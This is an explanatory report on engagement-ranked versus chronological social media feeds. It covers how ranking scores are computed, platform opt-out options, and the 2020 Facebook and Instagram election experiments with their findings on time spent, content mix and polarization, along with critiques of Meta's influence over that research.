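# What happens when users switch off engagement-optimized feeds: experiments, opt-out data and lessons for AI oversight

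## What exactly is switched off, and what replaces it?

On the largest social media platforms, software called a recommender system selects and orders the posts in each user's feed. Most of these systems use engagement-optimized ranking, which orders posts by how likely a model predicts the user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. The older chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without scoring them for predicted engagement. Many platforms now offer some way to opt out of the ranked feed, and the European Union requires the very large ones to do so, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. Researchers have also randomly assigned users of Facebook, Instagram and X to one kind of feed or the other to measure how ranking affects their time online, their reading and their politics.

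A user who switches off an engagement-optimized feed turns off one method of scoring posts and, on many platforms, the supply of posts from strangers. People often loosely call this "switching off the algorithm". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that newest-first order is also an algorithm, only a simple one.

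### From newest-first to ranked feeds

Facebook and Twitter began without a button for resharing, so users saw only posts written by the people and pages they subscribed to. Resharing let a post spread from follower to follower and reach people who had never heard of its author. Facebook was early to drop strict time order. By 2010 it ranked items with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined a hand-written estimate of how much a user wanted to hear from the poster, a weight for the type of item (photos above text, for example) and the item's age. Newer items usually came first, though an older post from a close friend could rank above them. Machine learning later replaced the hand-written estimates.

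For most other users, the change came around 2016. Twitter introduced its ranked feed that February, and Instagram, which reported that its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, also began ranking posts. TikTok launched that year with a main page that hardly depends on whom the user follows.

Instagram's figure is the main argument for ranking. When a feed holds more than anyone can read, time order makes what a person misses depend on when they open the app. It also favours accounts that post very often, which *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert group's report on recommender systems, lists among the drawbacks of chronological feeds. Chronological feeds did come back, but as a second tab or a menu item beside a ranked default. Bluesky, a smaller network, goes further and lets users build and share their own feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation*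 (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of these.

### How a ranked feed is built

Moehring and colleagues divide the work of building a feed into four stages. The platform first removes posts that break its rules. It then picks a few hundred candidates, posts that might interest this user, from a pool that can run to billions. A quick, rough method is enough for this step. The ranking stage gives every candidate a score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for other purposes, such as keeping one prolific author from filling the screen. All this happens each time someone opens or refreshes the feed. Twitter reported in 2023 that its system ran about 5 billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average.

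X, as Twitter has been known since 2023, has published an unusually detailed account of its current version. According to X (2026), candidates for the "For You" feed come from two sources, recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A single model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability of fifteen different actions. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

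score = (weight₁ × probability of action 1) + (weight₂ × probability of action 2) + …

The platform sorts candidate posts by score and shows the highest-scoring ones. The probabilities behind the scores come from records of past behaviour. In Narayanan's summary, most major systems predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts.

In this example with invented numbers, a platform counts only likes and comments, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a comment, and a user has three candidate posts.

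| Post | Age | Followed account? | P(like) | P(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's new photo | 10 minutes | Yes | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Stranger's argument | 9 hours | No | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 |
| News post | 1 hour | Yes | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |

A ranked feed might show a nine-hour-old argument first, then a photo, then a news post. The chronological feed would show the photo and then the news post, but leave out the argument because the user does not follow its author, unless an account the user follows had reshared it. Switching feeds therefore changes both the order of the posts and which posts are eligible to appear. The change in eligibility can be large. Moehring and colleagues report that roughly half of the candidate posts on X came from accounts the user did not follow.

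The ranking in this example also depends on the weights. If a comment counted no more than a like, the photo would score 0.21 and the argument 0.18, so the photo would lead. The argument overtakes the photo once a comment is worth more than about 1.43 likes. This can happen without any engineer preferring arguments. The probabilities in the table are higher than is typical, since Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that a user engages with below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

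Platforms have changed their ranking weights considerably, so each experiment tested the ranking in use that year. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. After its staff found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight for comments high. In spring 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, which it had already changed once by the time Narayanan wrote *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* for the Knight First Amendment Institute. That formula did not appear to count a reader pausing on a post without liking or replying, but the 2026 list does.

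X's current ranking weights cover much more than likes. According to Social Media Today, which cites a Business Insider reporter's reading of code that X released in August 2026, a like adds 0.5 points to a post's score, a repost about 1, a reply 5, and copying the post's link to share it elsewhere 20. Negative reactions subtract points: 31 for a block, 43 for "not interested", 59 for a mute and 234 for a report. A predicted 1% chance of a report therefore subtracts 2.34 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a reply adds. An engagement-optimized feed can thus penalize some of the reactions a post provokes. But few readers report anything, and a post that draws many replies and no reports scores very well.

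Outsiders cannot check that the code X publishes is the code it runs. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said that an earlier release, in January 2026, did not give outsiders the kind of transparency they could use. The August release added the weights, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but it did not make this check possible.

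### What "off" can mean

Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, reviewed the major platforms after the EU's rules took full effect in February 2024 and recorded what users would find if they wanted to turn off recommendations.

| Platform | What replaces the recommendations | How the user gets there |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Contacts' posts, newest first | A lasting setting, or a one-off choice |
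| TikTok | Most popular videos in "For You"; followed accounts, newest first, in "Following" | A lasting setting |
| Facebook, Instagram, X | Followed accounts, newest first | A separate view; the ranked feed remains the default |
| YouTube | Subscribed channels, newest first | A separate page |
| Snapchat | Friends' posts mixed with unfiltered posts from others | A setting |
| Pinterest | No off switch found | None |

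A chronological feed and a non-personalized feed are different things, although platforms use both to meet the same demand. TikTok's popular videos show the difference most clearly. The platform stops using the individual's record to choose videos and shows what has been popular with people in general, usually in the same country or region, so other people's engagement still drives the selection. In the worked example, the friend's photo would vanish because only a few acquaintances have seen it, and the stranger's argument would probably come first again if the rest of the region found it as hard to ignore as this user did. Sitra called TikTok's version "pretty useless", and its reviewers thought Snapchat's was worse.

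The feed can also be replaced by an almost empty page. YouTube shows one to people who have turned off their watch history and have little of it stored, which leaves them to search or open their subscriptions. They watch less because less is on offer, so a fall in their viewing time would be little evidence that one way of ordering videos is better than another.

Sitra warns that turning recommendations off does not stop a service from collecting data about users' behaviour or profiling them. YouTube's recommender still chooses what is suggested after each video, even for someone who arrived from the subscriptions page. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024), platforms reported that the chronological feeds they test internally typically kept some quality filters and rules for variety. The ranking formulas of the feeds they were compared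 with contained many terms besides predicted engagement.

### How researchers measure the difference

Whether an off switch works depends on its effect, uptake and persistence. Effect is what happens to people when someone moves them to the other feed. Uptake is the share of users who turn the option on when they have the choice, which can differ widely from the share who say they would. Persistence is whether those who switched still use the alternative weeks later. A feed might benefit its users a lot but have little overall impact because hardly anyone picks it. Or many might pick it and drift back, which is easy to do on Facebook, Instagram and X because the ranked feed remains the default.

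People who choose a chronological feed may be more interested in news, or more fed up with the platform, than people who don't, and any later difference between the groups could come from that. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random, which companies call an A/B test. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, habits and everything else, so a difference that appears afterwards comes from the feed or from chance. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers who run such studies, treats experiments on the real platform as the gold standard because participants see the change where they normally read.

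Both groups must also be observed over the same period. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports a simulation, based on retweet records, in which a chronological feed lowered activity by 1.5 retweets per user on average but raised it in about a third of the months. A researcher who compared only the month before a switch with the month after could therefore find either a rise or a fall in activity.

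A switch-off experiment moves some users of a ranked feed to an unranked or non-personalized one, while a switch-on experiment moves some users of a chronological feed to a ranked one. The two effects may not be equal and opposite, because people who have spent years on a ranked feed have already picked up habits and followed accounts there. A seven-week study of X ran both tests side by side.

Compliance is the extent to which participants keep the feed they are assigned. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a chronological feed, 600 keep it, and 400 go back to the ranked one. If the new feed cuts use by 10 minutes a day for those who keep it and by nothing for those who leave, the average cut over all 1,000 is 6 minutes. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not everyone complied. Dropping the 400 would bias the comparison,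 because those who gave up probably differ from those who stayed, and researchers can't tell which members of the other group would have given up too. Researchers who want the effect of the feed itself can divide the 6 minutes by the 60% who complied, which gives 10 minutes, if they assume that assignment had no effect on the rest. The 6-minute figure is more useful to a platform or regulator that wants to know what changing the default would do while people remain free to change it back.

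Outcomes such as political attitudes have no natural unit like minutes, so studies often express effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people differ on the outcome. If people's warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 s.d. is 2 points. If the outcome follows a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Each estimate also has a margin of error. A result of 0.02 s.d. with a range from −0.03 to 0.07 is consistent with no effect or a small one in either direction, but makes a large effect unlikely.

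Another difficulty is that most academic experiments last only weeks. Platforms can measure longer-term effects with a holdout group, a random set of users whom they keep off a feature, sometimes for a year or more. In a test of this length, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that several companies have kept holdout groups on chronological feeds, and that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back, with the gap lasting months or years.

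Even a long, well-run test of this kind misses some effects because it treats each user as separate from the rest. When a few thousand people move to a chronological feed, everyone else stays on the ranked one and people keep writing posts for it, so the participants see the same arguments and headlines that ranking has encouraged, in a different order. Their friends may also change in ways that affect the participants indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues raise this concern about the companies' own holdouts, which measured effects on viewers but not on the people who post.

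## What happened when Facebook and Instagram users were given chronological feeds in 2020?

In the autumn of 2020, researchers gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for the three months around the US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent much less time on the platforms than people who kept the ranked feed, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The political attitudes of the two groups did not measurably differ.

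The experiment was part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a joint project of outside academics and researchers at Meta, then called Facebook. Facebook (2020) promised independence, transparency and consent when it announced the project that August. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 colleagues to join them. According to the team's own summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. Meta covered the costs but did not pay the academics. The project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, still thought that Meta's control over the agenda had reduced the academics' independence, according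 to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

### Who took part and how the test worked

Meta drew its sample from American adults who had used Facebook or Instagram in the past month, and placed invitations at the top of their feeds between August 31 and September 12. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe the procedure most fully in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which covers another experiment in the project that removed political advertisements. They write that the team aimed for extra participants from swing states and extra Black and Hispanic participants. After about a week, the team noticed that liberals were accepting more often than others, so it began inviting more users whom Meta's software classed as moderate or conservative.

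The project advertised to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) consented to take part, as Iyer reports. They agreed to answer several surveys and share records of their activity on the platform, and they could withdraw at any time. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Some participants also let NORC track the apps and websites they used, according to its *2020 Election Research Project*.

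Participants answered two surveys in September, before the feeds changed. Researchers then assigned them to groups at random, first sorting them by party, race, number of friends and whether they lived in a swing state so that the groups would match closely on these traits. The chronological feeds ran from September 24 to December 23. Participants answered three more surveys during that time, in October, in the two weeks after election day on November 3, and in December. People were therefore still using the new feed when they answered the later questions about attitudes, on average about a month and a half after the switch. Participants earned $5 to $20 for most of these surveys. Meta's logs recorded time spent, likes, comments and posts seen, so these figures did not depend on participants' memory.

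The volunteers were not typical users, so the main estimates for attitudes weight their answers to make the group resemble all adult monthly users of the platform in predicted ideology, number of friends, political pages followed and days active.

### Time, likes and rival apps

The participants were already heavy users. On Facebook, people who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time there each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The switch therefore cut time on Facebook by about 21% (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some summaries, including Iyer's, wrongly give the cut as 73%.

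Likes, comments and reshares also fell. Shorter visits explain only part of the drop, because people with the chronological feed also engaged less with the posts they did see, The Verge reported in Kelly's *Chronological feeds won’t fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests*. This is unsurprising, since the chronological feed replaced a system built to find posts that users would react to.

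Some of the time went to other apps. Tucker told Marketplace, an American radio programme, that Facebook users with the chronological feed used Instagram more and that Instagram users with it turned to TikTok. Time on TikTok rose by 36%, or 2.19 hours over the 91-day study (about a minute and a half a day), and time on YouTube by 20%, or 5.63 hours (a little under four minutes a day). Both apps rank by predicted engagement, so for a small part of their time these users had exchanged one engagement-optimized feed for another.

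### What people saw instead

The team's summary gives the change in each kind of content as a percentage of its former share. For example, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% on Facebook, from 2.6% of posts to about 4.4%. The table shows all the changes as shares of the feed.

| Share of posts seen | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
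|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% (up 15.2%) | 5.3% | 5.6% (up 4.8%) |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% (up 68.8%) | 1.3% | 1.6% (up 22.1%) |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% (down 43%) | 1.6% | No decrease |

Although political posts made up a larger share of the chronological feed on Facebook, people may have seen slightly fewer of them because they spent less time there. The average participant in the project's control group saw 267 posts a day. If that number fell by the same 21% as time spent, people with the chronological feed saw about 211. Political posts would then have dropped from about 36 a day to 33, posts from untrustworthy sources would have risen from about 7 to 9, and uncivil posts would have fallen from about 9 to 4. This is a rough calculation, since people may scroll faster through a feed that interests them less.

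The chronological feed also changed the political mix of sources on Facebook. The researchers used a Meta model to estimate whether each friend, page and group leaned left or right. They called a source "like-minded" if it leaned the user's way and "cross-cutting" if it leaned the other way. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from cross-cutting sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences rose from about 26% to 33%. Facebook's ranked feed in 2020 therefore showed users more from both sides than the chronological feed did, although people often accuse ranked feeds of hiding the other side's views.

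All these figures reflect how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts in autumn 2020. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Kelly in July 2023 that the company had since changed its algorithms a great deal and cut political content further.

### Why untrustworthy content increased

Untrustworthy content probably rose because Facebook's ranking system had been limiting the spread of some of it, although critics often blame ranking for spreading misinformation. The company lowered the ranking of groups and websites that repeatedly shared misinformation. Emmanuel Vincent, Héloïse Théro and Shaden Shabayek measured the effect of this policy in a 2022 study cited in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024).

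Such a demotion works by lowering a post's score. Suppose a post from a website with a record of false stories scores 0.40 for predicted engagement, and the platform halves the scores of such sites. The post's score falls to 0.20, which puts it below a friend's photo with 0.30. A chronological feed orders posts by time instead of score, so the demotion has no effect. If a user follows the site, or has friends who keep resharing it, all of its recent posts are back in the feed.

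According to Iyer's summary, another paper from the project traced how posts spread on Facebook between July 2020 and February 2021. Views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, at about the time Facebook introduced its "break the glass" emergency measures. If those measures worked partly through ranking, the ranked feed showed less misinformation than usual that autumn, and the 68.8% would overstate the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in an ordinary month.

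Demotion may not be the whole explanation, because untrustworthy sources that post very often would also gain from newest-first order. The experiment compared two complete feeds, so it cannot separate these causes. Researchers would have needed a third group to separate them, with a chronological feed from which Facebook still removed or demoted the sources it had flagged.

Facebook users saw less uncivil content in the chronological feed, which fits the same explanation. In 2020 the ranking formula still gave comments a high weight, and insults tend to draw replies. Ranking by predicted engagement would therefore promote uncivil posts, and any demotions Facebook applied to them apparently did not cancel the effect. Switching to the chronological feed removed both this promotion of uncivil posts and the filtering of unreliable sources.

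### Attitudes, knowledge and participation

Before seeing any results, the researchers wrote down their prediction that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. They also expected it to reduce issue polarization, the distance between the two parties' supporters on policy questions such as immigration. Finally, they expected participants to see less news, and therefore to know less about the campaign and take less part in politics.

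On both platforms, the surveys detected no difference in polarization between people with the chronological feed and those with the ranked feed, either in their feelings or in their positions. The two groups had similar knowledge of the candidates' policies and recent events, and they reported voting, signing petitions and attending rallies at similar rates.

These results are fairly precise. Guess and colleagues chose samples large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization of 0.032 s.d. on each platform, and the margin of error was about 0.03 s.d. in either direction. That is 0.6 of a point on the 100-point warmth scale in the earlier example, so the experiment rules out anything but a very small average change over these weeks.

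The experiment's margin of error, 0.03 s.d., equals nearly a year and a half of growth in affective polarization in the United States, which has risen by about 0.021 s.d. a year on average since 1978. If ranked feeds caused all of that growth at a steady rate, three months without them would change polarization by only about 0.005 s.d., which is too small for the experiment to detect. The null result is therefore evidence against a large, quick effect on individual users, but much weaker evidence against a slow one.

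### Removing reshared posts

Three other experiments from the project changed something other than the order of the feed. Two ran on Facebook over the same three months as the chronological experiment and used the same control group figures, so a quirk in that control group would affect the results of all three. The third paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram.

| Experiment on Facebook | Use of the platform | Unreliable sources in the feed | Affective polarization |
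|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | About 21% less time | Up 68.8% | No detectable change |
| No reshared posts | About 5% less time | Down 30.6% | No detectable change |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No significant change in time | Down from 0.76% to 0.55% of posts, on a narrower definition | No detectable change |
| Account deactivated | About 83% fewer days of use | Does not apply | Down 0.031 s.d., not significant |

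In the reshare experiment, Facebook kept its ranking but removed all posts reshared by friends, groups or pages. Participants spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group (64% more than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more) and did not measurably shift to other apps.

The content of the feed changed far more than the time users spent on it. Political content fell by nearly a fifth and political news by more than half, from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%. Posts from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, because much of what friends post was made by other people. Posts from groups made up most of the difference.

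According to Andrew Guess, also a lead researcher on this experiment, reshares carry more reliable news than unreliable news. Removing reshares, the main channel for viral posts, reduced both and lowered participants' news knowledge by about 0.07 standard deviations. Their polarization and other political attitudes did not measurably change.

Both changes moved people away from what the standard feed would have shown them, but untrustworthy content rose by two thirds in the chronological feed and fell by almost a third in the feed without reshares. A chronological feed that includes reshares still shows people whatever their friends pass on.

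### Showing less from like-minded sources

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the worry that social media traps people among those who agree with them. They first found that, among all American adults who used Facebook monthly, the median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Only about 7% of the median user's feed concerned politics.

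The experiment included 23,377 people. Facebook assigned half of them to a feed that ranked everything from like-minded friends, groups and pages lower, including family photos. The researchers chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some users with an almost empty feed. Participants did not know which group they were in. Over the three months, posts from like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. On an average day, the treated group saw 92 such posts out of 255, and the control group saw 143 out of 267.

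Most of the space went to sources that leaned neither way, which rose from 25.6% to 35.9% of the feed. Cross-cutting sources rose less, from 20.7% to 27.9%. A platform that removes posts from a user's own side can replace them only with other posts it has available, and most people follow few accounts from the other side. Uncivil posts fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, and posts from sources that had repeatedly shared misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%.

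People also partly compensated for the change. They liked and commented on like-minded posts less often in total because they saw fewer. But they were more likely than the control group to react to each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to react to each cross-cutting one. Their total time on Facebook did not change significantly.

The researchers chose eight measures of political attitudes in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The estimated effect was 0.03 s.d. or less in either direction for seven of them. It was 0.056 s.d., with a wider margin of error, for the eighth, which measured how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. The data ruled out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on any of the eight. Because small average effects can hide large ones in particular groups, the researchers also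 ran 272 comparisons by ideology, political knowledge, digital skills and earlier exposure. None showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources but did not increase it, because an increase might have harmed participants. They note that removing such posts may calm people less than adding them would inflame them, a limit that also applies to the chronological experiment. A later experiment on X addressed this problem by moving people in both directions.

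### Paying people to leave

A stronger test is to have people leave the platform entirely. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for one week, so that both groups went through the same steps but stayed away for different lengths of time. The comparison covers the five weeks when only the first group was still being paid.

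Most of the paid group stayed off their platform as agreed. On a normal day about 90% of participants used their platform, but during those five weeks only 15 to 20% of the paid group did. The researchers adjusted their estimates for the people who came back early.

Affective polarization fell by 0.031 s.d. among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 s.d. among those who left Instagram, but neither result was significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Effects on issue polarization and on belief that the election was legitimate were close to zero, and the margins of error excluded effects above 0.04 s.d. Turnout changed by no more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

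People who left Facebook took less part in politics, by 0.167 s.d., mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. They also knew less about the news, by 0.098 s.d. For comparison, college graduates in the control group scored 0.54 s.d. higher on news knowledge than people without a degree. People who left may also have become slightly better at telling true statements from circulating falsehoods, by 0.042 s.d., and shifted their reported votes away from Donald Trump, but neither result met the significance threshold.

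In this experiment, five weeks without Facebook changed affective polarization by roughly 0.03 s.d., so it would be surprising if five weeks of the same posts in a different order changed it much more. A larger effect is still possible, because leaving a platform removes the influences that moderate users' views along with those that inflame them. The people who quit also still lived among friends who had not. Felton (2026) stresses this limit of such trials in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*.

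Leaving Facebook or Instagram also improved people's mood a little. A 2025 analysis of the same two experiments, listed in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*, found that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Facebook gain came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram gain from women under 25.

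People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps and 1 more on news apps, which together replaced about a quarter of the 43 minutes a day that the control group spent on Facebook's mobile app. Those who left Instagram replaced more than half of their 16 minutes a day on it, almost entirely with other social apps. After the payments ended, from the election to the end of December, people who had left Facebook spent 23% less time on it than the control group, and people who had left Instagram spent 15% less time on that app.

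## Do the 2020 results show that feed ranking does not matter?

Switching off ranking in the 2020 experiments changed what people saw and how long they stayed, so the results do not show that ranking is unimportant. The null result applies only to attitudes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, drew a broader lesson, saying the study showed that Meta's algorithms have "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs", according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. The political scientist Kevin Munger hoped the results would end some criticisms of "the algorithm" that rest on mechanisms he thinks do not exist. He also took the fall in time spent as a sign that the chronological feed is a worse experience. That inference is shaky, since people who left Facebook altogether felt slightly better.

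The results count against the hope that a chronological feed would quickly make users' politics more moderate. How much more they show depends on what the ranked feed was like that autumn, how much Meta influenced the research, how long the test ran and what everyone else was reading.

### Emergency changes to the ranked feed

Facebook changed its ranking while the experiment was running. In a 2024 letter to *Science* (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out that Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" changes around the election to slow the spread of voter-fraud claims. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. They altered the control group's feed, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with an emergency version of the ranked one.

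The public knows what only some of the 63 measures did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) lists twelve from a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack. Some demoted a post in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 40% likely to break the rules lost 40% of its distribution. Others demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, publishers with low scores for news quality, and users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Facebook also stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old.

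To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a Meta dataset that counts views of news links on Facebook. They classified more than a thousand news sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for accuracy, and got similar results with ratings from another company, NewsGuard. Between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year around the experiment. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, which is the same difference as the 68.8% rise, measured relative to the chronological feed.

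By a rough calculation, the chronological feed would still have shown more untrustworthy content than ordinary ranking without the emergency changes, but the gap would have been smaller than the measured 68.8%. If the changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, ordinary ranking would have shown 3.4% untrustworthy content instead of 2.6%, and the chronological feed's 4.4% would be about 28% higher. But the drop began on November 3, and the experiment had started on September 24. If the cut applied only to the last 51 of the 91 days, ordinary ranking would have shown about 3.0%, and the chronological feed's share would be about 46% higher.

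These figures are only indicative, because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from an account with two or more reports against it. A surge in election misinformation may also have affected the estimated drop. The timing of Facebook's measures does not fully match the drop either. According to Jackson, Facebook ended the demotion of voter-fraud keywords on November 30 and several other measures in December, then brought them back after January 6, but the lower share of untrustworthy views lasted into March.

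The researchers stood by their methods and results, but conceded in a reply that the results "might have been different" under other changes to the algorithm. Meta said it had been open with them about its actions during the study, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor in chief, told the newspaper that the paper needed no correction. He and a colleague still wrote an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), to accompany the letter, because another election was coming and they wanted people who cited the paper to know about the concerns.

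The criticism seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's ranking protects people from unreliable sources in an ordinary month. It has little bearing on the fall in time spent, which was large and matches what companies have found in their own tests. The letter has no data on attitudes. If the ranked feed was unusually calm that autumn, it could have hidden a polarizing effect, but nobody has measured one. If Bagchi and colleagues are right about the cause, the 24% change they report is evidence that ranking matters, because users saw a different mix of news after Facebook changed its rules for scoring posts.

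The feed ranking tested in 2020 is also out of date. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, examined 5.2 million posts by 40 news organizations and found that Facebook had made news less visible during those years. Tucker and Allen, in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, warn that later changes to a platform can invalidate earlier findings. Joshua Tucker was one of the two academics who led the 2020 project.

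### What Meta controlled

The dispute over the emergency measures is partly about who knew what, and Meta held most of the information. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, sat in on about 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours watching the team and interviewed 41 of its members. He judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he described how the two sides divided control.

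| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Funding | Meta paid for the study; the academics took no money |
| Data on individual users | Meta kept it; the academics could check the code and watch analyses run |
| Changes to test on the platform | Meta ruled out newly invented designs |
| Research design and methods | The academics |
| Interpretation and wording of the papers | The academics |
| Veto | Meta, on privacy and legal grounds |
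| Order in which the papers appeared | A joint decision, which Meta guided |

The academics could have seen the raw data by becoming temporary employees of Meta, as other researchers have done. Times Higher Education reported that they refused in order to stay independent, so they had to rely on Meta's staff to run the analyses. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, academics asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood the answer to be no. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had held back or there had been a misunderstanding.

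The order of publication raises a similar doubt. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments on the platform to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. As a result, the first headlines were mostly about null results. One innocent explanation is that experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's other studies and easier to place in a leading journal. Wagner thought the evidence fitted both the innocent and the suspicious explanation. He was more critical of Clegg's public statement, which he said went beyond what the papers showed. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back after the academics leading the project objected.

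None of this suggests that Meta altered the findings. The company's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. Several of the researchers and Wagner told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that Meta had supplied nearly all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Other researchers can apply for the project's data through an archive at the University of Michigan, according to FPF (2023), a privacy think tank, although Meta can require a privacy review before they publish sensitive material.

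Meta's influence over the research questions remains a concern. Some of the academics wanted to design new feeds and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta would not allow it. The experiments could therefore compare Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, but not with a better ranking. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) traces this kind of problem to the structure of the field, in which technology companies hold the data scientists need and fund much of the research. Outsiders also cannot easily check for tampering. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms, unlike scientists running experiments, register nothing in advance, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its algorithm for the study.

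### What three months can rule out

Political attitudes change slowly, and an election campaign is a poor time to test whether they soften. Wagner told Hendrix that the team would ideally have started two Januaries before the election and given some people the new feed early and others late. But the project began in the spring of 2020, and the researchers rushed to design their studies and get ethical approval.

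Within those limits, the estimates are precise. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) reviewed the three experiments that altered Facebook's feed and found that every estimated effect on affective polarization was below 0.03 standard deviations. The margins of error rule out an average shift of two points on the 100-point warmth scale after about six weeks, but not a shift of half a point.

Some experts expected an effect of about half a point. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a researcher who wrote down forecasts before seeing the results reported that all the predicted effects on survey outcomes were 0.02 s.d. or smaller. Someone who expects effects that small from a change lasting a few weeks learns little when a study detects none, whatever they believe about the effects over ten years.

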